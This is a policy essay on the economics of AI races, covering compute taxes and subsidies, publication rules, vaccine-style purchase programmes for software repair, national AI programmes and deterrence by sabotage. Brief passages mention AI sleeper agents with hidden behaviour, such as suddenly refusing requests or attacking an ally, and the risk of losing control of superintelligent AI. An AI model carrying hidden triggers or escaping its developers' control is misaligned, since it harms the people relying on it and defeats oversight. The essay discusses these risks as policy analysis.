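A tax on chips makes both capability research and safety research more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines which effect is larger. In its model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but may also make its system harder to control.

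Suppose performance and safety each improve with the square root of the compute spent on them. A developer that doubles both budgets then gets 41 percent more from each. What happens to its overall safety depends on how much harder a better system is to control:

- If safety falls in proportion to performance, the two effects cancel out.
- If it falls with the square of performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster drop by 29 percent.
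- If it falls only with the square root of performance, those odds improve by 19 percent.

More expensive compute makes developers shrink both budgets, so it reverses these results. It improves safety only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where *θ* is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. *α* is the percentage by which safety improves with 1 percent more safety compute, and *β* is the same for performance. Jensen and colleagues point out that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. A government therefore cannot easily tell on which side of the line AI falls.

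*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that limits on compute can help or harm, but for a different reason. It studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of thinking tasks. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but less dangerous when there are few, because they then put enough of the extra resources into safety. The effect on danger reverses once there are so many firms that AGI is, on average, bad for the firms themselves.

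A government could also subsidise compute for only one developer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also values having advanced AI sooner, the result does not strictly hold.

Smaller subsidies can backfire. Jensen and colleagues studied a race in which one developer was twice as productive as the other and the government halved the price of compute for one of them. When better performance makes safety somewhat harder, it is best to subsidise only the stronger developer, because its larger lead reduces some of the competitive pressure. When better performance makes safety much harder, it is best to subsidise neither.

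Government help for the more careful developer can also increase the risk of a disaster. A careless developer that falls behind is more likely than a careful one to cut its safety spending to catch up. If the two differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the careless one is often safer. Jensen and colleagues find a reliable case for helping the careful developer only when its rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. They checked these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove them in general.

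### Fewer competitors

When more labs race, each considers a smaller share of the danger and can take the prize from more rivals. In Gan's model the hurdle is 5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into research, finish in 27.7 months and run a 53 percent risk. Four labs race as fast as the model allows and run an 81 percent risk. For a single lab, the formula gives the same hurdle as a common rule.

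These figures are based on the assumption that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with every lab that Gan adds, from one up to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that having more competitors speeds up a race. In their model, when a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed. Firms may even race when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), Dziuda explains that this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the rest enough support to work on both safety and capability.

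A merger ends the race between the merging labs, but customers also lose the benefits of competition between them. Gan's model contains no prices, so it cannot show whether the gain in safety outweighs this loss.

A government could also start its own project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help if the project puts safety before speed, even though adding a competitor would by itself be expected to make the race worse. Part of the benefit comes from private firms behaving more cautiously in response. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious even when it falls behind, which may be hard for a government that has told voters it must win.

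### Immediate publication

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. Labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without being ordered to, because publication removes both the contest and the hazard externality.

If three labs shared all their research, none could get ahead, because its rivals would have each discovery as soon as it did. Each lab would also take full account of the danger. When labs do research separately, a lab that speeds up gets all of the time it saves but bears only a third of the added danger. When they share research, one lab's extra effort produces a third of the speed-up and a third of the danger that the same effort by all three would produce, so the lab weighs time against danger in the same proportions as the industry as a whole.

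Publication removes a lab's head start only if it is complete and immediate. A lab that can wait a few months before publishing regains its lead. It could also do its best work in private while using what others publish, as Celera did with the human genome. Foreign labs could read everything that is published too.

Publication slows labs partly by making research less rewarding. This is useful when labs are moving too fast, but it would have been a poor way to speed up vaccine development.

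Labs could also let outsiders see how capable their unreleased systems are, without publishing how they built them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside the companies, because hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, making progress visible matters only at intermediate levels of danger. Firms race anyway when the danger is low, and when it is high enough they can keep holding back no matter how late they learn of each other's progress.

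### One lab's restraint and a common rule

If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves.

The rivals slow a little because each now has almost an even chance of the prize instead of one in three. They would lose more in a catastrophe, and a further lead would add less to what they already expect. By Gan's formulas, this lowers their hurdle from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent. But if the prize is smaller relative to the labs' ordinary business, a modest slowdown by one lab can make the others go faster.

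Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. Both models predict that competitors will slow down if the commitment is large, but Gan's numbers suggest that they could slow down only a little.

A promise by all the labs would also be hard to keep. At the pace of the common rule, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, but a lab acting alone needs 8.3 percent to accept it, so every lab would gain by breaking the promise unless somebody enforced it. This may be why some companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita argues that such requests need not be public-spirited, because a rule for everyone relieves a company of the pressure to keep up.

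The AI Futures Project proposes several forms of a common rule. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which labs may use their compute only to serve customers. A more lasting rule would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 5 percent lengthens the takeoff period to about 33 months and lowers the risk to 40 percent, even if labs spend no more than usual on safety.

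Auditors with access to the labs' internal systems would check how the labs used their compute. The auditors might struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would require labs to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they set aside for safety. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then be funding discoveries that its rivals could use for free. This works the same way as immediate publication but covers only part of a lab's work.

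A fixed limit on research slows labs at the wrong time. It adds most of the extra months early in the takeoff, when AI is less capable, but Gan's calibration puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. Another proposal is to bar labs from using AI models less than nine months old in their research, which would slow the later stages more.

The AI Futures Project's ideal measure is a cap on the risk each lab may create, for example 1 percent a month, with several independent groups assessing that risk. Labs could then move quickly when it was safe and would have a reason to choose safer designs. But labs would try to influence the assessments, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute are cruder but harder to abuse, because they are the same for everyone.

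The risk also depends on how long the rule may delay AI. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays labs by at most 12 months, compared with a race, still leaves a 47 percent risk.

### The measures compared

The figures in the table are for three labs with a full-speed risk of 75 percent. They come from Gan's model, except for the inference about split orders. Without any of these measures, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

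| Measure | Effect on speed | Effect on safety | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize three times as large | Faster: 14.6 months | Worse: 81% risk | A goal that the public wants sooner and a separate safety test |
| Half the prize shared equally (inferred) | Slower: 29.4 months | Better: 49% risk | Public orders that make up much of the prize and pay at the end |
| Safety share of 25% at every lab | Faster: about 16 months | Better: 53.6% risk | A limit on speed as well, to keep the full benefit |
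| Higher compute price for everyone | Slower | Better or worse | Performance that outgrows safety as compute increases |
| Very cheap compute for one developer | The favoured developer pulls far ahead | Better if the subsidy is very large, uncertain otherwise | Rivals that cannot keep up and a developer that does not value speed for itself |
| Two labs instead of three | Slower: 27.7 months | Better: 53% risk | No new competitors |
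| Immediate publication of capability research | Slower: 69 months | Better: 6% risk | No delays or private research, and no foreign rivals using the results |
| Restraint by one lab | Rivals slow slightly | Better: 57% risk | A lab willing to give up its chance of the prize |
| Common rule on research | Slower: 69 months | Better: 6% risk | Inspection and penalties at every lab, and permission for a long delay |

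## How far the vaccine model fits AI

Several writers have called for an Operation Warp Speed for AI, but they want the government to fund different things. Some want more capable AI sooner. Others want to protect AI companies from spies, make AI systems safer, or help hospitals and utilities defend themselves against attackers who use AI.

### The proposals

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye calls for the rapid development of an AI system that automates machine-learning research and fits ten years of progress into one. The government would define the target and the tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate the supply of computing power and keep out foreign spies. Laye is certain that this would work within a year, but he gives no evidence for that timescale.

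*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety protocols, to prevent a race between them. The project would also speed up construction of highly secure, government-owned data centres, which could support work on either AI safety or capability.

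Other proposals focus on security. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants a national effort to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage by almost any attacker. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot to test leading companies' AI for hidden behaviour, such as suddenly refusing requests or attacking an ally.

The largest group of proposals concerns software. In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage proposes using AI to find and fix flaws in open-source code, which anyone can use for free, and funding better tools for the people who defend power grids and water supplies. IFP puts the cost at $2.4 billion over three years, plus contributions from industry. Another IFP proposal is to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many errors in how programs use memory, before 2030. Such errors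 cause about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in the code the proposal targets.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) follows the vaccine programme most closely. Ee and Kraprayoon propose first deciding which defenders need help soonest, then turning AI models into tools that a hospital or water company can use, and finally sending engineers to install them. The title refers to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

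### Vaccines and AI compared

The table applies the five conditions for a mission programme, followed by the three tests of whether speed is dangerous.

| | COVID-19 vaccines | More capable AI | Tools that repair software |
|---|---|---|---|
| National importance | High | High | High |
| Urgency | Deaths every week | Mostly pressure from rivals | Attackers may soon have similar AI |
| Need for coordination | Many agencies, firms and suppliers | Companies already organise the work | AI companies, programmers, hospitals and utilities |
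| Defined goal | 300 million doses by January 2021 | No agreed finishing line | Flaws repaired without breaking the software |
| Private market | Paid too little for speed | Pays heavily for speed | Pays too little for weak defenders and free software |
| Who bears the harm of haste | Volunteers and patients | Partly people outside the industry | Mostly users of a bad repair |
| Value of second place | High | Uncertain | High, because another tool may catch different flaws |
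| Outside test | Large trials and a regulator | None that experts agree on | Hidden flaws and copies of real systems |

More capable AI most clearly fails the market condition. Companies already spend heavily on it, and Laye himself observes that the most prominent researchers have moved to a few commercial labs. Vaccine makers had too little reason to hurry. An AI company expects to lose customers if a rival finishes first, so paying it to hurry would strengthen an incentive it already has.

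Capability is also a poor target for a contract. The Institute for Progress advises governments to use the method when they can ask industry for something explicit, narrow and achievable without a major scientific breakthrough. It doubts that the method would speed up products like the smartphone, because nobody knows in advance what customers want. Laye admits that artificial general intelligence is hard to define, so he chooses the narrower goal of automating AI research. That goal is easier to specify, but reaching it would not end the race. In Gan's model, the dangerous takeoff period starts at about that point.

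The United States also lacks an equivalent of the FDA for AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models, but the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that it has too few resources and too little power to assess the most advanced threats independently. A purchase contract could require a safety test, but someone would first have to develop a convincing one. A dangerous system could also harm people in other countries, who would have no say in the contract.

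Better security against theft is easier to justify, though its effect on a race is mixed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead can be more careful about safety, and theft would shrink that lead. But if the security measures also hide a company's progress from its competitors, they could weaken the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

### Why defenders spend too little

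Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as chronically short of money and skilled staff for security. Security companies have little reason to design products for such small and varied customers. These organisations got by partly because human attackers were scarce, but AI makes attacks cheaper.

Repairing open-source software can be worth far more to all its users together than to any one of them. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a flaw that costs each of them an expected $500 a year, and repairing it costs $200,000 (the numbers are invented). The repair would save $5 million a year in total, but no single organisation would pay $200,000 to save $500 a year. A vaccine that protects strangers has the same problem, because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

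In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found. Mozilla has its own programmers, but FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes other organisations finding flaws faster than they can check and repair them. Public money would therefore do more good if it paid for repairs rather than for finding more flaws.

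Safety research has a similar market failure, because rivals can copy a published method for free. Companies may also be reluctant to fund a test that could delay their own products. However, a government cannot commit to buying "safe AI" as it can repaired software, because researchers do not agree on what would prove that an AI system is safe. Grants suit this work better, with purchase commitments reserved for the parts that outsiders can test.

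### A purchase commitment for software repairs

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments promise to buy defensive tools that reach a set standard. Here is one way to do it, again with invented numbers.

The product in this example is a tool that finds and repairs serious flaws in open-source software used by hospitals and water companies. The government admits four companies. Each must spend $40 million to develop the tool and has a 50% chance of success, independent of the others. Every company that passes the test within 18 months gets an order for 4,000 repairs at $20,000 each, worth $80 million. Each company's expected revenue is therefore $40 million, which covers development but not running costs, so a real order would have to be somewhat larger.

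On average two companies pass and the government pays $160 million. There is a one in 16 chance that none passes, in which case it pays nothing, and an equal chance that all four pass and it pays $320 million.

The government could instead give a single order to the first company to pass. Each company would then have a 23 percent chance of getting it, so the order would have to be worth $171 million to attract them. The average cost to the government would still be $160 million, because the four companies have to recover that much in development costs. But a company would gain by finishing a week before its rivals, and might skimp on checks to do so. If every company that passes by the deadline gets an order, finishing a week early earns nothing extra, but the government's bill is less predictable. Robertson and Wu also favour several partners and published criteria because these help the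 government avoid creating a single national champion.

To test each tool, an independent laboratory gives it programs containing 300 hidden flaws. The tool passes if it repairs at least 180 of them, or 60 percent. A tool that could repair only half of such flaws would pass by luck about once in 3,000 attempts. If the test had only 20 flaws and the same 60 percent threshold, that tool would pass one time in four, so a company could retake the test until its tool passed.

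The repairs must also leave the software working. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Even if 180 repairs break nothing in the test, the true breakage rate could be as high as 1.7 percent by the 3/*n* rule for rare side effects, or about 67 breakages in an order of 4,000. Users should therefore install new repairs on a few machines first. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories provide "digital twins", software copies of the systems that run physical infrastructure, so that companies can test tools without endangering a real water supply.

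A company could still earn money without making anyone much safer:

| How a company could game the rules | A better rule |
|---|---|
| Repair thousands of easy, harmless flaws | The buyer chooses the flaws and pays only for serious ones |
| Split one repair into several | Pay once per flaw, however many changes it needs |
| Add a flaw to open-source code and repair it later | Pay only for flaws that predate the programme |
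| Block the attack used in the test but leave the weakness | Test each repair against attacks the company has not seen |
| Copy repairs that somebody has already published | Use flaws that nobody has published |
| Send in large numbers of poor repairs | Pay only after the software's maintainers accept a repair |

Maintainers, the programmers (often volunteers) who look after open-source software, already receive large numbers of mostly useless AI-generated fixes, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*. The programme should pay them to review fixes, at the same rate whether they accept or reject them, so that they have no financial reason to approve bad ones.

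If the laboratory keeps a real flaw unpublished for its test, everyone who uses the affected software stays exposed. It can instead plant flaws in private copies of programs, but these may be easier for a tool to detect than real ones. Using a mixture would help, with the laboratory reporting the real flaws to maintainers as soon as the test ends.

The test also measures repaired flaws, whereas the public wants fewer successful attacks. An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. If a hospital's software has ten serious flaws and the tool has an independent 60 percent chance of repairing each, the chance that it repairs all ten is only 0.6 percent. Even at 95 percent per flaw, the chance is 60 percent. Repairing some flaws still makes attacks more expensive, which is Brundage's stated aim, but a 60 percent repair rate protects the public much less than a vaccine that prevents 60 percent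 of cases.

A government can discover some loopholes by paying people to exploit them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list from IFP, proposes this for technology that checks how data centres use their chips. Teams would receive small groups of AI computers and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on this technology and that none of it is mature, so prizes and research grants make more sense than a large order.

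The right size for a software programme is very uncertain. *Patching all security relevant open source software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates the median cost of repairing most open-source vulnerabilities at $1.9 billion, with a 90 percent range of $31 million to $168 billion. A small first order would show the government what a repair costs before it committed billions.

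### Speeding up protection first

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 in a paper on threats to humanity's survival. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022. They distinguished technologies that make a dangerous technology safer from those that defend people against it and those that replace it with something less dangerous.

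Suppose attackers will get a new tool in 8 months and defenders will need 14 months to prepare. The defenders are then exposed for six months. Bringing the defence forward by four months reduces that to two, and so does delaying the attackers by four months. Bringing both forward by four months leaves the gap at six.

Fist, Burga and Hwang argue in *Preparing for Launch* that the order in which AI capabilities arrive matters because earlier developments influence later ones. IFP argues that companies, left alone, will tend to build whatever is easiest and most profitable first, and it wants the government to push safety and security technologies ahead of destabilising ones. This requires a good guess about which technologies mainly protect people, but not a prediction of the whole future of AI.

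Restricting access to a dangerous model can give defenders time to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "differential access" for keeping AI's hacking abilities from attackers while helping defenders to use them. Models that anyone can download have tended to lag the best ones by about eight months. If that continued, attackers could have something like Mythos by December 2026, eight months after Anthropic gave its partners access. Most of the work in a three-year programme such as Patchlight would come after that date, though it could help against later models.

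Access restrictions also delay useful products, make companies' claims harder to check and exclude organisations the developer has not chosen. If defenders don't use the extra time to repair their systems, the restrictions mostly postpone attacks.

The vaccine model fits biological defence better than most AI safety work, partly because regulators know how to test a drug and the private market for pandemic drugs is weak. IFP's list argues that attackers are limited mainly by information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment, which take longer to build. It recommends advance purchase commitments for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, manufacturing capacity that is always ready, and $80 million a year to detect new pathogens early. Whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon is still disputed, and the measured effect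 was not significant as of mid-2025. But these defences would also help against a natural pandemic.

### Objections to subsidising safety

Protective technology can also help attackers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, acknowledged in remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2026) that AI can speed up exploiting flaws as well as finding and patching them. A buyer can reduce the risk by restricting who may use the tool and by favouring work that is of little use to attackers, such as rewriting old code in Rust.

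Research on AI safety can also speed up AI capability. A training method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers and researchers. If a grant brings better safety forward by six months and greater capability by two, the net gain is four months. If the figures are the other way round, the grant makes the problem worse. Funders can rarely measure either effect in advance, so they have good reason to prefer work with little commercial use.

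When safety costs less, companies may also go faster, which in Gan's model cancels part of the improvement. This effect should be weaker for defences that mainly protect outsiders. For example, repairing hospital software gives a lab little extra reason to hurry if it never considered the harm to hospital patients.

Governments might also become less cautious. IFP suggests that stronger defences could raise the level of AI capability at which the United States would need to slow development. That would be valuable if the defences also worked against new dangers, but repairing a country's software would not protect it against, for example, an AI system that its developers could not control.

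Public money may also replace private spending. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* announces funding to help maintainers deploy fixes, and OpenAI is working with the security firm Trail of Bits on the same problem. If a government pays for work that these companies would have financed anyway, they can spend the savings on making their AI more capable. The government can limit this by requiring the companies to match its funding, or by paying for things they neglect, such as engineers for small hospitals.

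### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest closest to the worked example. Its AI Cyber Challenge offered prizes for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Cybersecurity Dive describes the resulting open-source tools as far cheaper to run than Mythos. The contest showed that several teams could meet a testable goal, but a hospital may still not install a tool that wins a prize.

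Another American agency, ARPA-H, is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme to build automatic repair tools for hospitals. It brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital staff, and one team is building digital twins of whole hospitals. This is push funding, and it deals with the practical problems that a contest leaves out.

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as people intend. In February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Even if those projects shared the whole £27 million, they would average only about £450,000 each. Small grants are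 a reasonable way to explore many ideas, but the Alignment Project is closer to an ordinary research fund than to a mission programme.

In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and coordinates their repair. The Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and Defense run it together, which resembles the coordination behind Operation Warp Speed. But it relies on existing powers and resources, so it gives small utilities no new money for repairs.

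The same month, the government announced more than $5 billion for using AI in scientific research (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is more than 50 times the combined funds of UPGRADE and the Alignment Project. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urges Congress to fund open-source programmers, small businesses and local utilities. With such money, Gold Eagle could choose the most serious flaws and the government could pay companies to repair them.

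## National AI programmes and foreign rivals

The $5 billion for AI in science is for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is one of many ways governments now support AI. Public support can increase speed (results sooner), capacity (chips, data centres and electricity), security (protection against theft or a blockade) or safety (systems that don't harm people). Each affects a race differently. For example, more capacity lets every company that can use it go faster, while security against theft mainly helps the leader.

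### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission. It plans to connect its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data to the best AI available, as Jamison describes in *The Genesis Mission* (2026). Partner companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* lists the problems the department chose to begin with, including fusion power and the electricity grid.

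The Genesis Mission has neither the single product nor the near deadline of a mission programme, though people have compared it to the Manhattan Project. By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month's awards included $159 million for the second phase of its research, as Graham reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). Twelve projects share that money, an average of about $13 million each.

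About 15 federal agencies have committed the $5 billion. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, but this consists of computing time, access to AI models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The value of this help depends partly on what the companies charge for their own products.

The mission's future budget is uncertain. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The department is operating on temporary funding that runs out on 11 December. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting money from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock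 One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The Genesis Mission mainly speeds up science. Gil told FedScoop that people overlook that it is "AI for something" (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). It therefore adds less to the race for more capable AI than its size suggests, although it gives AI companies a prestigious customer and valuable scientific problems to work on. Gil also cites competition with China as a reason to move quickly (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

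### Chips, data centres and defence

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for American chip factories, along with a tax credit for 25 percent of a company's investment. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025, but companies have to start building by the end of 2026 to get it. The Act adds manufacturing capacity and some security, because most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of grants to Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Taxpayers will share in the profit if Intel does well, which they did not do with Moderna's vaccine.

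Announcements at official events can make private investment look like public spending. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launched Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The companies and their investors were to provide the money. The federal government has helped data centres mostly by speeding up permits and offering sites on government land. In November 2026 Trump announced that companies trying to build data centres abroad would face penalties, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

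In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. Operation Warp Speed similarly split its orders among several companies. But $200 million is very little compared with what a frontier lab hopes to earn from private customers, so the contracts hardly change the reward for coming first.

### Chinese and European programmes

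China has spent heavily on chips. The third phase of its state chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A separate 60 billion yuan fund for the AI industry followed in January 2025. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly concerns the use of AI. It calls for the newest AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027.

The European Commission's InvestAI plan of February 2025 aims to raise €200 billion, including €150 billion from companies and investors. The public share includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. Europe's closest equivalent to the Genesis Mission is RAISE, which gives scientists access to AI and computing power. It started as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million.

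| Programme | Public money | Private money | Mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | $2.5 billion, largely in services | Speed in science |
| CHIPS and Science Act | $39 billion, plus tax credits | Most of the cost of the factories | Capacity and security |
| Stargate | None announced | Up to $500 billion | Capacity |
| Pentagon contracts | Up to $200 million for each of four labs | None announced | Speed in military use |
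| China's third chip fund | $47 billion | Little | Capacity and security |
| China's AI industry fund | $8 billion | Little | Capacity and speed |
| InvestAI | €50 billion | €150 billion | Capacity |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | None announced | Speed in science |

The sums cover different periods, and some are targets or upper limits, so they do not show which government spends most. None of the programmes in the table is mainly for safety. Britain's Alignment Project, which funds safety research, has £27 million, less than any of them.

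### The case for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The Commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders. Vaccine makers had received similar ratings in 2020.

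The Commission wanted the United States to win. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had given another reason to seek a healthy lead, arguing that a country could use part of it to make its AI safe. If safety work takes eight months, a country a year ahead can stop to do it and still finish first, while a country three months ahead cannot. Aschenbrenner also thought the United States could use its lead to negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

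The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give 0.4. Doubling the lead raises the safety level to 0.8, but if the project that doubles the lead also doubles enmity, it stays at 0.4.

A single project could also end the race between American companies. Suppose three American labs and one Chinese lab are equally advanced. In Gan's model, four competitors run an 81 percent risk of catastrophe. If the American labs merge, two competitors remain and the risk falls to 53 percent.

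This assumes that two governments compete no harder than companies do. Each lab requires a 10.6 percent reduction in hazard to accept another month of delay when four are competing, but only 5 percent when there are two. Governments, however, may believe that coming second means defeat. If a month's head start mattered 2.25 times as much to them as to companies, Gan's formula implies that two governments would also require 10.6 percent, so the merger would not have lowered the requirement.

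Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, credit a national project with two other advantages. Safeguards would be easier to apply in one place, and fewer people could get hold of dangerous AI. They still think the project would be too dangerous. To succeed, it would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep control of its own AI, turn its technical lead into lasting power and prevent anyone from using that power to take over the government.

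A merger could also leave the country dependent on one approach. The project could avoid this by funding several safety methods at once, just as the Manhattan Project funded several ways to enrich uranium.

### The case against

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, risks losing the race, starting a war or losing control of the AI.

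The risk of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can count a rival's missiles but cannot easily tell how powerful its AI systems are, so two countries may each believe they would win a war. Competition may also lead them to automate military decisions, which leaves less time to think in a crisis. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may also attack before that happens.

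Rendall and colleagues acknowledge several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. A first strike therefore seems unlikely now, but it would become more tempting if one country's AI were visibly improving itself.

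A lead is supposed to reduce the risk of losing control of superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase it, because competitors would have less time for safety research and would keep more of their work secret. They also doubt that the winner would use its lead to improve safety. The Trump administration has made global AI dominance its goal but, in their view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

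A national project also concentrates power. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home as well as stop one abroad.

These objections do not show that leaving the companies alone would be safer. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a national project and light regulation of private labs. They think a national project carries more risk of war and dictatorship, while light regulation carries more risk that terrorists or criminals will misuse AI. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means to halt AI development worldwide.

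### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a different argument against a Manhattan Project for AI. If the United States tried to build a technology that might let it dominate the world, a rival would respond. It could spy on the project, secretly damage the software or, in the worst case, attack the data centres. Because each country can do this to the other, neither can safely rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

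Sabotage by a rival country would work like the fine in the game between two firms. In that game, a firm that goes fast gains 32 in the contest and loses 15 through accidents. Suppose a country faces the same gain and loss, sabotage would lose it another 30, and its rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing that it is racing in time to sabotage it. The expected loss from sabotage is 24, which brings the total loss to 39. This is more than the gain of 32, so the country does not race. If the country hides its project and the chance of discovery falls to 50 percent, the total loss falls to 30 and the country races.

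Deterrence depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects and damage them. Barnett and Scher think both are probably possible today, because training the best AI takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. They also point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. A sprint to protect AI from almost every attacker, like the one Nevo proposes, could therefore make a lead more secure but weaken deterrence.

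No judge reviews sabotage, as one can review a fine. A government might attack a harmless project by mistake, or its target might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond. These measures should reduce the damage, but a government could still misread what its rival was doing.

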